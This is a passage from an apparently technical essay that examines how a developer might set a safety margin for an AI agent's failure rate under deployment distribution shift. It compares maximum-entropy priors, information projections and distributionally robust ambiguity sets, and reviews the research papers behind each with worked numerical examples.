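where r is the radius. The highest average loss in the ball serves as an upper bound on the loss under the true projection, the one that unlimited testing would give. Sutter and colleagues state that with N independent tests the chance of the true loss exceeding this bound shrinks roughly as e^(−rN).

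For a finite number N of tests with m possible outcomes, the bound is e^(−rN) multiplied by (N + 1)^m. The textbook chapter *Information Theory and Statistics* explains both factors. The count for each outcome can be anything from 0 to N, so there are at most (N + 1)^m possible sets of counts. Any one set whose proportions lie at relative entropy r from the true probabilities has a probability of at most e^(−rN). The probabilities of all the misleading sets therefore add up to at most the product of the two factors.

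This extra factor can change whether the agent passes. Suppose the developer estimated the agent's 5% and 0.1% from 10,000 tests. Without the factor, a radius of 0.0003 brings e^(−rN) down to 5%. If s is at least 10% and the tests show exactly the expected rates, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.80%, and the agent passes. But there are four possible outcomes, since each task is unusual or ordinary and the agent fails or succeeds, which makes the factor about 10^16. With it included, the developer needs a radius of 0.004. The upper bound rises to 1.56%, and the agent does not pass.

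The rate e^(−rN) also fails for this agent. The proof relies on the rule that processing two distributions in the same way can't increase the relative entropy between them. That rule holds when the processing treats each case in a fixed way, but the information projection reweights cases, and giving rare cases more weight can increase the relative entropy. Suppose the tests happen to show a 3% failure rate on unusual tasks when the true rate is 5%. The relative entropy between the observed and true results is about 0.0001 nats in the test mix and 0.0005 after the projection, because unusual tasks now make up five times as much of the mix.

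The bound is therefore too optimistic when the facts imply that something rare in testing will be much more common in deployment. With 10,000 tests and a radius of 0.0003, the chance that the agent's true projected failure rate exceeds the bound is about 12%, not 5%. As N grows, the exponent falls at no more than about a quarter of the stated rate. The developer can reduce the problem by testing many more unusual tasks, or calculate the sampling error directly from the roughly 200 already tested.

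Sutter and colleagues describe the radius as a subjective choice that reflects the user's risk tolerance, and say that in practice people usually choose it by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-out data. Whatever the radius, the bound applies to the failure rate under the projection and not to the rate in deployment, where s could be 30% even if the sales team is right that it is at least 10%.

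### What the experiments tested

Sutter and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data, in which each case had five features with values between 0 and 1. High values were more common in deployment, so the average of each feature rose from 0.50 to 0.53. They gave their method approximate averages for deployment and compared it with ordinary training and importance weighting over 1,000 runs. Its loss was lower and less variable than that of ordinary training. It performed about as well as importance weighting and varied less, even though importance weighting used the exact probability of every case in both distributions.

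They then used real records of 303 heart patients. They trained a classifier on only 20 of them, drawn from the oldest fifth of the men, and supplied the averages for the whole dataset to within 0.001. For some radii, the classifier made about as few errors as one trained on all 303 patients. This is impressive for 20 patients, but the averages included the proportion of people with heart disease and came from the same dataset that the researchers used to measure the errors. A hospital would rarely have such accurate averages for its future patients.

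The last experiment was on *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how one policy would perform from records of another. It used a small shop that chooses how much stock to order. There were five stock levels and four order sizes, so 20 combinations, and the researchers knew how often each policy led to each combination. They knew what each combination cost only from records collected under the old policy.

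The usual estimate multiplies each recorded cost by the ratio of that combination's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the old one. A few records with very large ratios can dominate the result, so analysts sometimes cap the ratio. Over 1,000 runs, Sutter and colleagues' estimate with a small radius was more accurate and less variable than the usual estimate, both uncapped and with a cap of 4.

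In the shop, the known frequencies determine the shift completely. In the other two experiments, the researchers supplied correct facts about the central part of the deployment shift. The results are good evidence that the method uses such facts efficiently, especially with little training data. They don't show how large a margin a developer should leave when the facts are as loose as "between 1% and 30%".

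### From a few facts to a prior over shifts

A developer can instead apply maximum entropy to the probabilities of different values of s. If the developer knows only that s lies between 1% and 30%, the maximum-entropy prior spreads probability evenly over that range. The average failure rate is then 0.86%, and s has a 40% chance of exceeding the breaking share of 18.4%. Given the same fact, the information projection left the failure rate at 0.198%.

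The two approaches can also give the same average failure rate but support different decisions. Suppose the developer knows only that the expected value of s is 10%. Van Campenhout and Cover note that the maximum-entropy distribution for a non-negative quantity with a given average is exponential, so its probability falls by a constant factor with each equal step upwards. Capping s at 100% makes almost no difference. The average failure rate is 0.59%, the same as when s is exactly 10%, but the prior also gives a 16% chance that the agent will exceed its limit.

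These probabilities depend on how the developer measures the shift, because the entropy of a continuous quantity is defined only relative to a chosen scale. An even spread over the logarithm of s treats a rise from 1% to 2% like a rise from 10% to 20%. It is just as much a maximum-entropy prior for the range from 1% to 30%, but it lowers the chance of exceeding the limit from 40% to 14%.

In *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) use a maximum-entropy prior to train classification trees, which sort cases through a short series of questions, such as whether a person is over 40, and then predict a label. Public health and social work agencies like these trees because staff can follow them. But the data often come from surveys, and people may answer differently if the wording or the interviewer changes. The prior therefore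 covers changes to individual answers, not changes in how often each kind of person appears.

For each feature, the user states a probability ρ that its value will be the same in deployment as in training. Justin and colleagues then assume a geometric distribution for the size of any change:

probability of a change of size k = ρ(1 − ρ)^k, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Increases and decreases are equally likely. If ρ is 0.8, for example, 80% of answers stay the same, 16% change by one, 3.2% change by two, and larger changes are rarer still.

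Justin and colleagues derive this prior from Jaynes's principle, but ρ alone doesn't determine it. The developer could keep increasing the entropy by spreading the remaining 20% evenly over a wider range of changes, up to a thousand or a million. The geometric distribution has the greatest entropy only if the average size of a change is also fixed, at 0.25 when ρ is 0.8. Using it adds the assumption that large changes are rare, which is reasonable for a reworded survey question but less so for a broken sensor. Justin and colleagues call the geometric distribution a generic choice for users with limited knowledge and allow others.

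### Turning the prior into a budget

Justin and colleagues don't average over the prior. They use it to decide which sets of changes to guard against, through a *likelihood-ratio test*. This compares the probability of a given set of changes with the probability of no change at all, which is the most likely outcome. With n people in the training data, the method guards against every set of changes for which the ratio is at least λ^n, where λ is a threshold between 0 and 1. For one feature, taking logarithms turns this condition into

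total size of the changes × ln(1 / (1 − ρ)) ≤ n × ln(1/λ).

The right side is a limit for the whole dataset, and changing one answer by one uses ln(1 / (1 − ρ)) of it. Changes to stable features use more of the limit, 2.30 when ρ is 0.9 compared with 0.92 when it is 0.6. With several features, the user adds up the amounts used by each and compares the total with the same limit.

To judge a tree, the method finds the smallest change that would make the tree misclassify each person it classifies correctly. It makes these changes from smallest to largest until it reaches the limit on total change. The share of people still classified correctly is the tree's worst-case accuracy, and training searches for the tree with the highest worst-case accuracy.

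A likelihood-ratio test often fails to cover most of the shifts that the prior predicts. With 1,000 people, one feature with ρ = 0.8, and λ = 0.85, the budget is 163 and each change of one uses 1.61, so the method allows for a total change of 100. The prior predicts a total of about 250, so nearly every shift drawn from it is outside the set that the method guards against. The worst-case assumption makes up for some of this, since 100 changes in the most damaging places may do more harm than 250 at random. Still, λ = 0.85 doesn't correspond to 85% confidence or any other level of confidence.

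### Gains and costs

Justin and colleagues tested their trees on 12 public datasets. They drew values of ρ around averages from 0.6 to 0.9, tried seven thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, and created 5,000 shifted test sets for each combination of settings. The robust trees raised worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48% and average accuracy by up to 4.85% compared with ordinary optimal trees. Thresholds between 0.75 and 0.9 generally worked best.

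With those thresholds, the robust trees were on average 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate when there was no shift. Even the largest gain in average accuracy was slightly smaller than this loss. Robust trees make sense for an agency that expects its survey answers to change or has to avoid a very bad result, but probably not for one that mainly wants good average performance and doubts that anything will change.

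Too large a budget can also make a tree useless for distinguishing between individuals. At λ = 0.5, the median tree had no splits and gave everyone the same label. Its worst-case accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy only because changing people's answers can't change that label.

The researchers also tested what happens when the user's ρ is wrong. They created further test sets with ρ lower by 0.1 or 0.2, higher by 0.1, or moved at random by up to 0.2, and the gains hardly changed. This suggests that users don't need to know ρ precisely. But all of these shifts followed a geometric distribution, so the experiment gives no evidence about shifts in which large changes are common or many answers change together.

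The agent can serve as a rough test of how much the threshold matters. Suppose the developer gives each ordinary task a 95% chance of staying ordinary in deployment and a 5% chance of becoming unusual. A task can change in only one way, so the likelihood ratio for one change is 0.05/0.95, and its price is ln 19 = 2.94. Dividing the budget per task, ln(1/λ), by this price gives the largest share of tasks that may become unusual:

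| Threshold λ | Largest share of unusual tasks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.37% |
| 0.75 | 11.8% | 0.68% |
| 0.5 | 25.5% | 1.35% |

With the test results and prior held fixed, the agent meets its limit only if λ is above about 0.62. It would pass in the range that worked best for the trees, 0.75 to 0.9, but that range came from survey-style datasets with artificial shifts, and there is no reason to expect it to suit an agent.

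Justin and colleagues let the user choose λ and suggest cross-validation as one way to do it. If the held-out data come from the reference distribution, they contain no shift, so they show how much robustness reduces performance but little of its benefit. A developer who chose λ this way would tend to pick a value close to 1 and have almost no margin. To choose it well, she would need data from a real deployment, or at least a reasoned view of how far deployments tend to differ from tests.

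## Checking whether a maximum-entropy margin is cautious enough

A maximum-entropy model assumes as little as possible beyond the stated facts, but how cautious that makes it depends on what the developer stands to lose. Mathematicians have proved that it is the most cautious choice for one kind of loss. But the agent's developer mainly wants to avoid releasing a system that breaks its limit, and the risk of that can be ten times higher than the maximum-entropy prior gives and still fit the same facts.

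### Where maximum entropy is the cautious choice

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to every possible outcome and then receives a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. This penalty is called *logarithmic loss*. The penalty is zero if she gave that outcome a probability of 100%, 2.3 if she gave it 10%, and infinite if she gave it 0%. If she knew the true distribution P, her best forecast would be P itself, and her average penalty would equal the entropy of P.

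Usually she knows only a few facts about P, such as an average. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, treat her problem as a game against an opponent who may pick any P that fits the facts. Writing L(P, q) for her average penalty, they show that

max over P of min over q of L(P, q) = min over q of max over P of L(P, q).

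The highest entropy consistent with the facts equals the lowest worst-case penalty that any forecast can achieve, and the maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast that achieves this minimum. Grünwald and Dawid trace this result for logarithmic loss back at least to a 1979 paper by Flemming Topsøe.

Jaynes's die, whose rolls average 4.5, shows why the maximum-entropy forecast works. The forecast's average penalty is 1.61 per roll if the die lands only on 4 and 5, equally often, and also if it lands only on 3 and 6, equally often. This penalty is the same for every die with an average of 4.5, because the logarithm of the forecast probability rises by a fixed amount from each face to the next, so the average penalty depends only on the average roll. No other forecast has a lower worst case, since any other would average more than 1.61 against a die that follows the maximum-entropy distribution.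 A forecast that gave 4 and 5 a probability of one half each would have an average penalty of only 0.69 if it were right, but an infinite penalty the first time a six came up.

The theorem requires the set of possible distributions to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible distributions is also possible. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) gives an example where the set isn't convex. Applied to the agent, the example's numbers would mean that unusual tasks make up either 10% or 95% of deployment, never anything in between. The usual rule picks 10%, which has the higher entropy, and so predicts a failure rate of 0.59%. If the true share is 95%, the agent fails on 4.8% of tasks. Grünwald calls such a guess dangerous and prefers the worst-case forecast, which puts the share of unusual tasks at 50%.

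*A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to predicting labels from inputs, where the quantity to maximise is the entropy of the label given the input. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) extends it to a form of entropy from quantum physics. Both versions still require a convex set.

### Each loss has its own entropy

Logarithmic loss suits data compression, and it suits a gambler who reinvests all her winnings. It's an odd way to score a decision about releasing an AI system. Grünwald and Dawid's main contribution is to extend the theorem to other losses by giving each its own entropy:

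H(P) = the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve when P is true.

The entropy for logarithmic loss is ordinary entropy. If the forecaster must name a single outcome and her loss is 1 when she is wrong, the entropy is one minus the probability of the most likely outcome. If she guesses a number and her loss is the square of her error, it is the variance. Under suitable conditions, such as a convex set of distributions and a bounded loss, a developer who wants the lowest worst-case loss should find the distribution that maximises the entropy for her own loss, then choose a best action against it.

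Suppose the agent's developer knows only that the expected share of unusual tasks is 5%. Her loss is 1 if she releases the agent and it reaches its limit, and 0.1 if she holds it back. The ordinary maximum-entropy prior is exponential and gives a 2.5% chance of reaching the limit, so under that prior releasing has the lower expected loss, 0.025. But the entropy for this decision is the smaller of 0.1 and the chance of reaching the limit. It is only 0.025 for the exponential prior, while some other priors with the same average have the maximum of 0.1. One of them gives a 27% chance of reaching the limit, so holding the agent back is the cautious choice, with a worst-case expected loss of 0.1 instead of 0.27.

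With squared error, the prior to use would be different again, because it would be the one with the greatest variance. For an average of 5%, that prior gives a 5% chance that every task is unusual and a 95% chance that none is. So which prior is least committal depends on the developer's loss, and the exponential prior is least committal only for a loss that she doesn't face.

Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should use maximum entropy. They also warn that planning for the worst case has its own problems, so even a developer with the right entropy has to decide whether to be that cautious.

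### Uniform training and diverse deployments

Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, make a related case for spreading training data widely. They consider every deployment distribution with entropy within γ nats of the maximum on a known domain, and find that training on the uniform distribution gives the lowest error rate on the worst of these deployments. The developer doesn't need to know γ to use the uniform distribution.

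If some region of the domain is rare in the training data, a classifier can be wrong throughout that region and still have a low measured error rate. It would then perform badly in a deployment concentrated there. When the training data is spread uniformly over the domain, being wrong throughout any large region raises the measured error rate substantially.

The proof assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the developer can reach the same error rate, below one half, whatever distribution she trains on. It doesn't account for sampling error or for the model learning some inputs more easily than others. Loukas and colleagues add that the theorem matters less when the developer has further information about deployment.

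Even the best training distribution may not keep the system within its limit. Suppose a classifier fails on 0.198% of uniformly drawn inputs, the same rate as the agent in testing. Loukas and colleagues' bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% only if γ is no more than about 0.008 nats, which is the entropy a uniform distribution loses when 0.8% of the domain is removed. If γ is 0.1 nats, which corresponds to removing about 10% of the domain, the bound rises to 4.5%.

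Few developers have uniform data, so Loukas and colleagues also tried giving more weight to training examples from sparse regions. On photographs from wildlife cameras that were not in the training set, a score that counts rare and common species equally rose from 31.0 to up to 35.5. On poverty estimates for new countries, the best version of the method left the correlation with the true values unchanged at 0.78. On some other datasets, they couldn't identify sparse regions accurately enough for the weighting to help.

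*The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences* (Sakthivadivel, 2025) connects maximum entropy with *Bayes-optimal* decisions, the ones with the lowest expected loss. Sakthivadivel considers a developer who knows a classifier's average loss and wants to infer the distribution of the true labels. In the maximum-entropy distribution, a label's probability falls exponentially as its loss rises. This distribution is optimal in the limit of infinitely many samples, provided the developer measures errors in the inferred distribution by relative entropy. The proof also assumes a convex loss and a distribution with a single peak.

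Relative entropy is the extra logarithmic loss from using the wrong distribution, so this result has much the same restriction as the original theorem. It also relies on the same kind of large-sample argument as the conditional limit theorem, and that argument provides little information about a shift caused by new customers. The tails of the distribution matter most for a safety margin, and Sakthivadivel notes that the method forces them to fall off rapidly and can still give a poor inference when the information is inadequate.

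### A known average says little about the tail

Suppose again that the developer knows only that the expected share of unusual tasks is 5%. Under the exponential prior, the chance that s exceeds the breaking share of 18.4% is

e^(−0.184/0.05) = 2.5%.

A prior with only two possible values can have the same 5% average but make the agent more than ten times as likely to reach its limit. It gives a 27% chance that s is 18.4% and a 73% chance that there are no unusual tasks. By Markov's inequality, no prior with this average can give a higher chance of reaching the limit. If a proportion p of deployments have a share of at least 18.4%, they alone contribute at least 0.184p to the average, so p can't be more than 0.05/0.184, or 27%.

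Much more ordinary priors than the two-point prior also have heavy tails. The two-point prior is contrived, since nobody believes that s must be either zero or exactly the breaking share. Perhaps 85% of customers use the agent for routine work, where 2% of tasks are unusual, and the other 15% buy it for their difficult cases, where 22% are unusual. The average is again 5%, and the agent breaks its limit for 15% of customers. A company that sells one product to two kinds of customer could easily face something like this, and an exponential distribution would describe it badly.

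Grünwald proves that if the developer knows the averages of certain quantities, the maximum-entropy prediction for another quantity's average is guaranteed to be correct only if that quantity is a constant plus a weighted sum of the known ones. The agent's failure rate, 0.001 + 0.049s, has this form, so its expected value is 0.345% under every prior with an average share of 5%, including the exponential and two-point priors. The guarantee does not cover the chance of passing the limit, because that chance is the average of a quantity that jumps from 0 (within the limit) to 1 (over it) at s = 18.4% instead of rising steadily with s.

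The guaranteed prediction doesn't require maximum entropy, because putting 5% into the formula gives 0.345%. Maximum entropy adds only the shape of the tail, and the average is not evidence for that shape.

A better reply is to give the method more information. Grünwald points out that the known facts can include the probability of an event. If the developer knows that 10% of deployments pass the breaking share, she can add this as a constraint, and the maximum-entropy prior will then give that event a probability of exactly 10%. This fully answers the objection if the developer has such a figure, but otherwise the exponential tail remains an assumption.

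### The answer depends on the scale

When the developer knows only a range for s, the maximum-entropy prior can be uniform in s or in its logarithm. If the range is 0.1% to 30%, the uniform prior gives a 39% chance of exceeding the limit and the logarithmic prior gives 8.6%. A developer willing to accept a risk of up to 10% would release the agent under the logarithmic prior but not under the uniform one.

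The logarithmic prior is also sensitive to the low end of the range, where shifts do no harm. If the developer lowers the minimum from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of exceeding the limit falls from 8.6% to 6.1%, although she has learned nothing new about large shifts. Under the uniform prior, the chance stays at 39%.

In the 1880s the mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a problem of this kind. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. A chord is long enough if its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. The chance is 1/2 if every distance from the centre is equally likely. It is 1/4 if the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area. It is 1/3 if one end of the chord is fixed and every angle is equally likely.

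*The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer to Bertrand's chord problem from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference, the rule that equal ignorance calls for equal probabilities. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, show that maximum entropy doesn't pick out one answer either, although some philosophers hoped it would. The set of chords has no natural measure of size, so we have to borrow one, such as length or area, and there is no principled way to choose among them.

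In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), Jaynes had tried to solve the problem by invariance. Bertrand's question leaves the circle's size and exact position unspecified, so Jaynes argued that any definite answer must stay the same when the circle is slightly larger or slightly to one side. Only 1/2 meets this requirement. He and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from the 128 that crossed it agreed well with the predicted distribution.

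But Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries. Moving the circle means different things depending on how one selects the chord, and Jaynes had assumed a procedure like tossing straws. Drory also describes an experiment that agrees with a symmetry argument but gives a different answer from Jaynes's. Symmetry can therefore help only after someone has specified how to select the chord.

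The same thing happens with the agent. A developer who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of s might want a prior that gives every doubling equal probability. That prior is uniform in the logarithm of s and gives an 8.6% chance of exceeding the limit. But she could apply the same reasoning to the share of ordinary tasks, which is between 70% and 99.9%, and a prior uniform in the logarithm of that share gives a 43% chance. Invariance doesn't determine which share she should use.

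Jaynes also conceded that reasoning alone cannot establish with certainty what will happen in a real experiment, and that a precise machine could toss straws to produce any distribution. His prediction relied on the tosser being unskilled. A company that chooses its customers and advertises the agent for particular jobs is more like the machine than like an unskilled tosser.

The other reply is to justify the scale, or more formally the *base measure*, the distribution treated as even before the developer adds any facts. Grünwald proves that once the developer has fixed a base measure, describing the problem differently no longer changes the result. For a die, symmetry justifies giving each face equal weight. When there is no comparable justification, he suggests a uniform measure over the possible values of whatever quantity the developer has averages for. That means a scale uniform in s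 if she has an average for s, and a logarithmic scale if she has an average for the logarithm of s.

This makes the choice less arbitrary, but Grünwald calls the result only a reasonable guess. The developer's decision to average logarithms should not make the agent safer. Records of s from earlier deployments would be a better base measure, because they show how often shares of each size occur.

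### An average can hide a high risk

Under the prior that is uniform between 0.1% and 30%, the average share of unusual tasks is about 15%. The expected failure rate is 0.84%, which is within the 1% limit even though the agent has a 39% chance of exceeding that limit. The failure rate averages 0.55% when the agent stays within the limit and 1.28% when it doesn't. The cases within the limit are more common and far enough below it to offset the others.

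That matters less if the limit applies only to a company's overall failure rate. With 100 independent customers of equal size, the overall rate would probably be close to 0.84%, although about 39 customers would have an agent that fails too often. But if a change in the market or a new feature affects all of them together, the company in effect has one draw from the prior, so there is a 39% chance that its overall rate is over the limit.

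Whether the margin is cautious enough also depends on whether all failures are equally harmful. In *Safe Probability*, Grünwald (2016) shows that a distribution can be reliable for one loss function and unreliable for another. In his example, someone knows the overall probability of an event but not how that probability varies with a second variable. Using the overall probability in every case is safe if the stakes are always the same, but not if they depend on the second variable.

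For instance, half of the agent's tasks might come from hospitals, where 9% are unusual, and half from shops, where 1% are. A developer who knows only the overall share of 5% can still correctly predict the overall failure rate of 0.345%. But if a failure costs ten times as much in a hospital as in a shop, the true expected cost is about 46% higher than she would calculate by using 5% for both.

The developer could remedy this by applying the limit to a bad case instead of the average, for example by requiring a 90% probability that the failure rate is at most 1%. Under the uniform prior, the 90th percentile of the failure rate is 1.42%, so the agent fails the test. Under the logarithmic prior, it is 0.93%, so the agent passes. At the 95th percentile, the rates are 1.50% and 1.21% respectively, so the agent fails under both priors.

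A percentile is the right kind of measure for a firm limit, but it depends on the tail, where the choice of prior matters most. The expected failure rate is easier to defend but may be irrelevant to the decision. I don't see how a developer who knows only an average or a range can avoid this trade-off by maximising entropy.

### What would make the tail trustworthy

A maximum-entropy model can still predict an average failure rate from a known average share, and it is the right forecast for someone who faces logarithmic loss. A developer who wants to be safe under every prior that fits the facts can also reject an agent if its chance of exceeding the limit is too high under maximum entropy. The maximum-entropy prior is one of those priors, so the worst of them gives at least as high a chance. Because the worst prior may give a higher one, a low chance under maximum entropy isn't enough for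 her to approve the agent.

Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to come with a "safety statement" that lists the inferences it can support, including whether they still hold under covariate shift. He admits that his formal theory is too complicated for this to become normal practice yet, but a simple statement about the agent would be easy to write. If the developer knows only that the average share is 5%, the statement would include the expected failure rate of 0.345% and leave out the 2.5% chance of exceeding the limit.

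More information can make that chance reliable, but some facts help much more than others. In this table, the developer always knows that the average share is 5%:

| What else the developer knows | Chance of reaching the limit under maximum entropy | Highest chance under any prior that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 27% |
| The share never exceeds 30% | 2.4% | 27% |
| The standard deviation of the share is 5 percentage points | 2.5% | 12% |
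| The share reaches 18.4% in 2% of deployments | 2% | 2% |
| The share never exceeds 15% | 0% | 0% |

The cap of 30% hardly helps because it is above the breaking share. Knowing the standard deviation more than halves the worst case but doesn't change the maximum-entropy figure, because an exponential distribution with an average of 5% already has that standard deviation. The two columns match only when the developer knows how often deployments reach the breaking share, or knows that they can't reach it.

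A deployer may be able to enforce a cap, for example by sending unusual tasks to people once these tasks reach 15% of the total, provided that the system can recognise them. The frequency of large shifts is harder to obtain because it requires records from deployments similar enough to the new one, and from enough of them to include an event that happens 2% of the time.

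## Setting a margin for the worst case in a set of shifts

A developer who has no such records can leave probabilities out of the calculation. She decides which deployment distributions are possible, finds the one under which the agent fails most often, and releases the agent only if it would stay within its limit even then. This is the idea behind *distributionally robust optimisation*. If U is the ambiguity set, the requirement is

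max over Q in U of (failure rate under Q) ≤ 1%.

When she has several designs, the optimisation consists of picking the one with the lowest worst-case failure rate. When s could not exceed 2.5%, agent B had a slightly lower worst-case rate than the original, agent A. If s could be as high as 7.8%, A would be better, with a worst-case rate of 0.48% against B's 0.64%. The size of the set can therefore change which design she chooses, as well as whether it passes.

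If the deployment distribution is in the set, the agent can't fail more often than the worst case, however likely each member of the set is. The calculation guarantees nothing about distributions outside the set, so the developer has to decide what could change in deployment and by how much. She can't determine either from test results on the reference distribution.

### Three ways to measure a shift

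Most ambiguity sets are balls, which contain every distribution within some radius of the reference distribution P. The choice of distance measure affects which shifts a ball includes.

A *relative-entropy ball* contains every distribution Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r. These distributions reweight the cases that can occur in testing but add no new ones. Rare kinds of task can become much more common within the ball. With a radius of 0.05 nats, a task's share can almost quadruple from 2% to 7.8%, but a 50% share can rise only to 66%.

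A *total-variation ball* of radius δ around P contains every distribution made by replacing at most a fraction δ of P's cases. The replacements can be anything, including tasks that never came up in testing. With δ = 5%, a task's share of cases can rise from 2% to 7%, or from 50% to 55%.

A *Wasserstein ball* allows cases to move instead of changing their weights. The developer chooses a distance between cases, such as the difference in the number of steps between two tasks. She then pairs the reference cases with the deployment cases so that they move as little as possible. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average movement under the best pairing, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the largest movement of any case. An average of 0.3 steps could mean that 10% of tasks become three steps longer or that 1% become thirty steps longer. A maximum of three steps rules out the second possibility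 but lets every task become three steps longer.

Suppose a task counts as unusual if it takes more than 20 steps, and another 8% of the test tasks took between 18 and 20. If every task can grow by up to three steps, s can rise from 2% to 10%, and the agent's worst failure rate is 0.59%. This kind of set suits gradual changes such as longer documents or noisier sensors, but it is much less useful when nobody can say how far apart two tasks are.

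*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a *Lévy–Prokhorov ball*, which combines the total-variation ball and the ∞-Wasserstein ball. Every case can move a short distance η, and a fraction ρ of the cases can move anywhere. Setting η to zero gives the total-variation ball, and setting ρ to zero gives the ∞-Wasserstein ball.

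### What may change matters more than the formula

For the agent, whether the set includes conditional shifts matters more than the choice between these balls. The breaking shift was 0.26 nats when only the mix could change and 0.0082 nats, about 31 times smaller, when the outcomes of individual tasks could change too. With a radius of 0.05 nats, the agent's worst failure rate is 0.48% if only the mix can change and 2.9% if the outcomes can change too. The developer would release the agent in the first case and reject it in the second, although the formula, the radius and the test results are the same.

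To compare the formulas fairly, we can make each ball just large enough to include a deployment in which 10% of tasks are unusual:

| Ball | Radius | Worst failure rate if only the mix may change | Worst failure rate if anything may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.084 nats | 0.59% | 4.0% |
| Total variation | 8% of tasks | 0.59% | 8.2% |

When only the mix may change, switching formulas makes no difference, because with two kinds of task both balls limit s to at most 10%. With many kinds of task, the two balls would give somewhat different answers. When anything may change, switching formulas changes the answer by a factor of two. Allowing anything to change, rather than only the mix, changes the answer by a factor of 7 or 14, depending on the formula.

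Some useful sets lie between these extremes. The developer could allow for a shift in the mix of up to 0.05 nats and for agent failure rates of up to double their measured values. The worst failure rate is then 0.97%, just within the limit. She would need a reason to stop at double, which may not be enough, since OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour were often off by more than a factor of two. But a doubling of failure rates is easier to discuss with the people who built the agent's tools than a shift measured in nats.

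### Radii from sampling theory

Many papers on distributionally robust optimisation choose the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, gives the standard radius for a 1-Wasserstein ball. For a large number of tests N, it is

[ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N)]^(1/d),

where β is the acceptable chance that the ball misses the true distribution, c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on how common extreme values are, and d is the number of measurements describing each case, or 2 if there are fewer than two. With one or two measurements, halving the radius takes four times as many tests. With ten, it takes about a thousand times as many. Guo notes that such a radius can therefore be very pessimistic when each case has many measurements.

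Long and colleagues say that practitioners can rarely compute the constants, so they usually tune the radius on held-out data and lose the formal guarantee.

But for a developer worried about shift, the main difficulty is that "the true distribution" in this theory means the one that produced the tests, so the radius covers only sampling error, not shift. With 10,000 tests of the agent, a 95% relative-entropy ball has a radius of about 0.0002 nats and lets s, the share of unusual tasks, rise from 2% to 2.3%. More tests shrink the ball, and with a million, s can reach only 2.03%. A deployment with 10% unusual tasks is far outside both balls.

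### Radii from data on the new conditions

Data from the deployment are much more useful. Suppose the developer runs a pilot with a new customer, and 12 of its 200 tasks are unusual. Her best estimate of s is 6%. A 95% upper bound on s is about 9.6%, which gives a failure rate of 0.57%. She only needs to know which tasks were unusual, not which ones failed. The pilot is too small to show whether the agent's failure rate on each kind of task has changed, so the bound covers only mix shift. It also applies only to customers like the one in the pilot.

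Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, apply the same idea to a self-driving vehicle. They assume that how other traffic behaves depends on something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model learns how prediction errors vary with that quantity. When conditions change, the vehicle observes the new value, generates artificial errors for that value and calculates a safety margin from them. The ambiguity set has to cover only the difference between the artificial errors and the real ones, which is much smaller than the difference between old and new traffic.

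The radius of the set of shifts is estimated from a few real examples of the new conditions. If there are none, examples are pooled from the most similar conditions seen before, which works only if similar conditions produce similar errors.

The researchers simulated a two-lane corridor with two other vehicles, and the observed quantity was those vehicles' sideways speed. They trained the generative model on five sets of conditions and tested it on those and five others. Margins from the original data led to frequent collisions when the vehicle planned its route once and never revised it. Margins from artificial data with no allowance for error also led to some collisions. With an estimated radius added, the vehicle was almost always safe, and its margins contained the other vehicles' paths at the target rate of 90% in all ten conditions. Four of the five unseen conditions lay between ones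 used in training, so the test shows that the method can work between known conditions but gives little evidence about conditions far from them.

### Learned radii

A model can also learn to predict the radius. It trains on many past problems in which the true distance between the expected and actual distributions is known. For a new problem, it predicts that distance from features such as the number of samples and how variable they are.

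The prediction may be too small, so Guo adds a correction by conformal prediction. On T further problems, he records how far the true distance exceeded the predicted one (a negative number if the prediction was too large). He sorts these T shortfalls from smallest to largest and adds the one in position

(T + 1)(1 − β), rounded up,

to every later prediction. With 99 problems and β = 5%, this is the 95th. The ball then contains the true distribution in at least 95% of new problems, provided that the new problems are *exchangeable* with the 99, meaning that their order carries no information. A deployment that differs systematically from everything before it breaks this condition.

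Guo tested what happens in that case. The target was 95%, and there were 1,000 problems in each of four conditions. This table shows how often the ball contained the true distribution, according to a numerical approximation of the Wasserstein distance:

| Condition | Ball centred on past data | Centre and radius predicted from context | Same, with an extra safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the range of the training data | 95.3% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
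| Below that range | 95.5% | 91.0% | 97.6% |
| Above that range | 95.5% | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| Predictive model's assumptions deliberately broken | 68.9% | 19.4% | 33.2% |

All three versions include the conformal correction. The learned ball, the more sophisticated method, met its target only when conditions resembled those in training, which is when a developer least needs an allowance for shift. When its assumptions were wrong, it failed to contain the true distribution four times out of five, and the extra safety margin helped only a little. In all four conditions, the plain ball centred on past data contained the true distribution more often than the learned ball without the extra margin, though the difference was small within the range of the training data.

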